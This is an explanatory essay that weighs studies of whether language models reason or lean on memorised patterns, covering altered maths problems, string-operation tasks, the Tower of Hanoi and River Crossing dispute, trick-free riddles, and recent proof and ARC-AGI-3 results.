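In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions of the same questions and fell when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picked over three days, some models subtracted the five kiwis that were described as smaller than average.

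An exact procedure should work whatever numbers a problem contains, although some numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Errors caused by the extra clause are better evidence of a shortcut, because nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters to the answer, so a model could learn to use them all. Most of the models tested predate reasoning models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5, a reasoning model, applied even the altered arithmetic of *MATHEMAGIC* almost perfectly when given the rule and many examples.

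Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to trace individual mistakes to common phrases in the training text. They used OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They made unusual versions of each task, for example by using longer numbers, decimals or binary. When it wrote out its steps, the model solved 82.0% of the ordinary school problems but only 25.6% of the unusual ones. The table shows its accuracy on three simpler tasks.

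| Task | Ordinary, direct answer | Unusual, direct answer | Ordinary, written steps | Unusual, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a formula | 33.3% | 11.3% | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 40.5% | 21.4% | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Capitalising a book title | 87.5% | 47.8% | 26.7% | 53.1% |

The researchers conclude that written steps widen the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual problems. For formulas, the gap grows from 22 to about 50 percentage points. But written steps also more than triple the model's accuracy on unusual formulas, and the ratio of ordinary to unusual accuracy falls from 2.9 to 2.3. Book titles provide clearer evidence that the model relies on memory, since it did much better on ordinary titles when it answered without written steps.

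To trace a mistake, the researchers took the model's 20 most probable choices for a token and compared their ranking with how often each followed the same preceding words in the training text. A close match suggests that the model was continuing a familiar phrase. For example, when it wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times" in a list, the number was wrong but common after "appearing". The researchers calculated similar scores for associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. The immediately preceding words scored highest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

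This percentage doesn't mean that memorisation caused two thirds of the errors, because one of the three scores has to be highest even if none of them explains the mistake. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the training text would remove the errors. Their results are consistent with a model falling back on common phrases when it is unsure, but they don't show what made it unsure.

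### Is chain of thought a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch so that they could control the training data completely. The problems used two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

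The models got every problem right when the sequence of operations was familiar. In one test, models trained on every sequence except "shift, shift" got only 0.01% of the "shift, shift" problems right, even though they wrote the correct intermediate string every time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the most similar sequence from training and that their apparent reasoning was a "mirage".

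The training data allowed this mistake. When "shift" came first, "rotate" always followed, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those problems and still be right every time. The training data for Marcus's network had the same kind of ambiguity. In another test, the models trained on only one order of the two operations and then had to use the other. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string but gave the right answer, because the order does not affect the result. Since every training problem used the same order, the models could solve those problems without using the instructions.

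Adding a share of about 0.015% of examples of the missing sequence was enough for the model to generalise quickly to the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that models need similar patterns in training. Another possible explanation is that the model had already learned both operations and needed only a few examples to rule out the shortcut.

They support their account with a theorem about the average loss, a measure of error, on test problems:

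R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here R_train is the loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. It guarantees good performance when the distributions are close, but does not predict failure when they are far apart, since a model with the exact algorithm would make no errors however large Δ was. If the distributions do not overlap, Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it excludes no possible test loss.

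Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected to an early version of the study that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters are weak evidence about large ones. He also argued that the task requires only computation. Reasoning models choose between approaches and often change direction after words like "wait", but applying two fixed operations doesn't require either. The later version partly answers the first objection. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with similar results. The second objection still applies, because they trained all these models to imitate short, fixed chains of thought.

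The models also failed on lengths they had not seen. After training on four-letter strings, they added or removed letters to make shorter and longer strings fit that length. This is good evidence that learning to write steps does not by itself produce a general procedure, which agrees with the theory of Kraus and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about models trained to reason on many kinds of problem.

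### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues used, which takes at least 2ⁿ−1 moves with n disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

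On small puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

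Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs. The researchers suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, which would fit a dependence on familiar examples. However, they could not check the training data, and the two puzzles also require different kinds of planning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was flawed. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the researchers counted failures on these puzzles as errors. Lawsen also argued that models stop early because the list of moves is too long, and quoted a model's output to that effect. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, though Lawsen ran only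 a few trials.

The criticism of River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger versions from their analysis. Output limits explain much less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the number at which the models collapsed. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, before length became a problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, and no model cut its answer short.

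The program is also weak evidence of general reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and models have probably seen its solution many times. But it does show that a model can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out step by step. Similarly, when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, it did not delay the collapse.

Single steps seem to have become less reliable on larger problems, as with GPT-3's multiplication. A model that made one mistake in every 40 moves would fail the five-disk puzzle more than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it.

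In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. They asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth.

The same model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and bringing one pair back, while the smaller ones require a search for a less regular sequence. The model could follow a simple routine for many moves, so the length of the solution was not what made the puzzle hard.

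Running a model inside a suitable program can prevent the collapse, as Meyerson and colleagues' voting system did with 20 disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the original approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. It attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as the solution gets longer.

### Riddles without a trick

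Familiar wording can also mislead much newer models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

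Nine models correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In contrast, 100 people correctly answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the cases where they got an altered riddle wrong.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model did this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the errors to particular memorised texts, which a drop in accuracy alone would not do. The link is a correlation, but a general lack of ability would not explain why models that recalled a riddle better did worse on its altered version.

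However, the researchers did not turn on extended reasoning for any model, and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about quick answers, but weak evidence about what the same models would do if they first wrote out their reasoning. The results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Both did about equally well on the original riddles, so memorising a riddle does not necessarily make a model repeat its answer.

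### Long multiplication, new proofs and unfamiliar games

How large a long multiplication a model can do without tools depends on how reliably it carries out each step. The results of Sinha and colleagues imply that GPT-5 made at most about one error per 10,000 steps when adding up numbers. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes about 800 steps: 400 products of digits and roughly as many additions. At the same error rate, a model would get about 92% of these problems right. With 100-digit numbers, which need around 20,000 steps, it would get only about 14% right unless it found and corrected its mistakes. These are estimates, since multiplying digits is a different task from keeping a running total, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. Even so, this limit is very different from that of earlier models, which failed on the middle digits of much smaller products.

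Recent results in mathematics are even harder to explain by resemblance to stored answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, 2026, that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but has only plus signs. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad−bc and the permanent is ad+bc. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

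No proof existed for a model to remember. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an argument that only resembled a proof would have failed the check. A model could still have combined techniques from known proofs, as mathematicians do. But if combining them into a correct proof of a new theorem counts as relying on similarity, the term no longer distinguishes a heuristic from reasoning.

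ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting, so a model cannot succeed by recalling the answers to fixed questions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the leading models scored less than 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). We cannot tell from these scores how much Astra had practised on similar games, and the difference of almost 30 points shows that the program around a model still matters.

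### How unreliable guesses can produce reliable answers

None of these results shows that a single forward pass has become exact. Suppose a model proposes the right next step in a proof only 30% of the time, but a checker rejects every wrong one. If each attempt is independent, the probability that all of k attempts fail is 0.7ᵏ, and the probability of completing a proof of n steps is

(1 − 0.7ᵏ)ⁿ.

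A 100-step proof succeeds about 92% of the time with 20 attempts per step, and more than 99.9% of the time with 40. The proof would still be correct even if the proposals came entirely from heuristics.

Real proofs are messier than this calculation, because a valid step can lead nowhere and a model may have to abandon a whole approach. The calculation also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of proposing the right step. If nothing in training makes the model consider that step, more attempts will not help much. Similarity to training examples may therefore still influence which ideas a reasoning model tries, even when it no longer determines which answers the model accepts.

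Performance also depends heavily on how well the reasoning is checked. Lean rejects every invalid step, but a model that checks its own chain of thought may repeat the mistake it is checking for. The riddles have no formal checker, so the model itself has to detect that the familiar answer does not fit the question.
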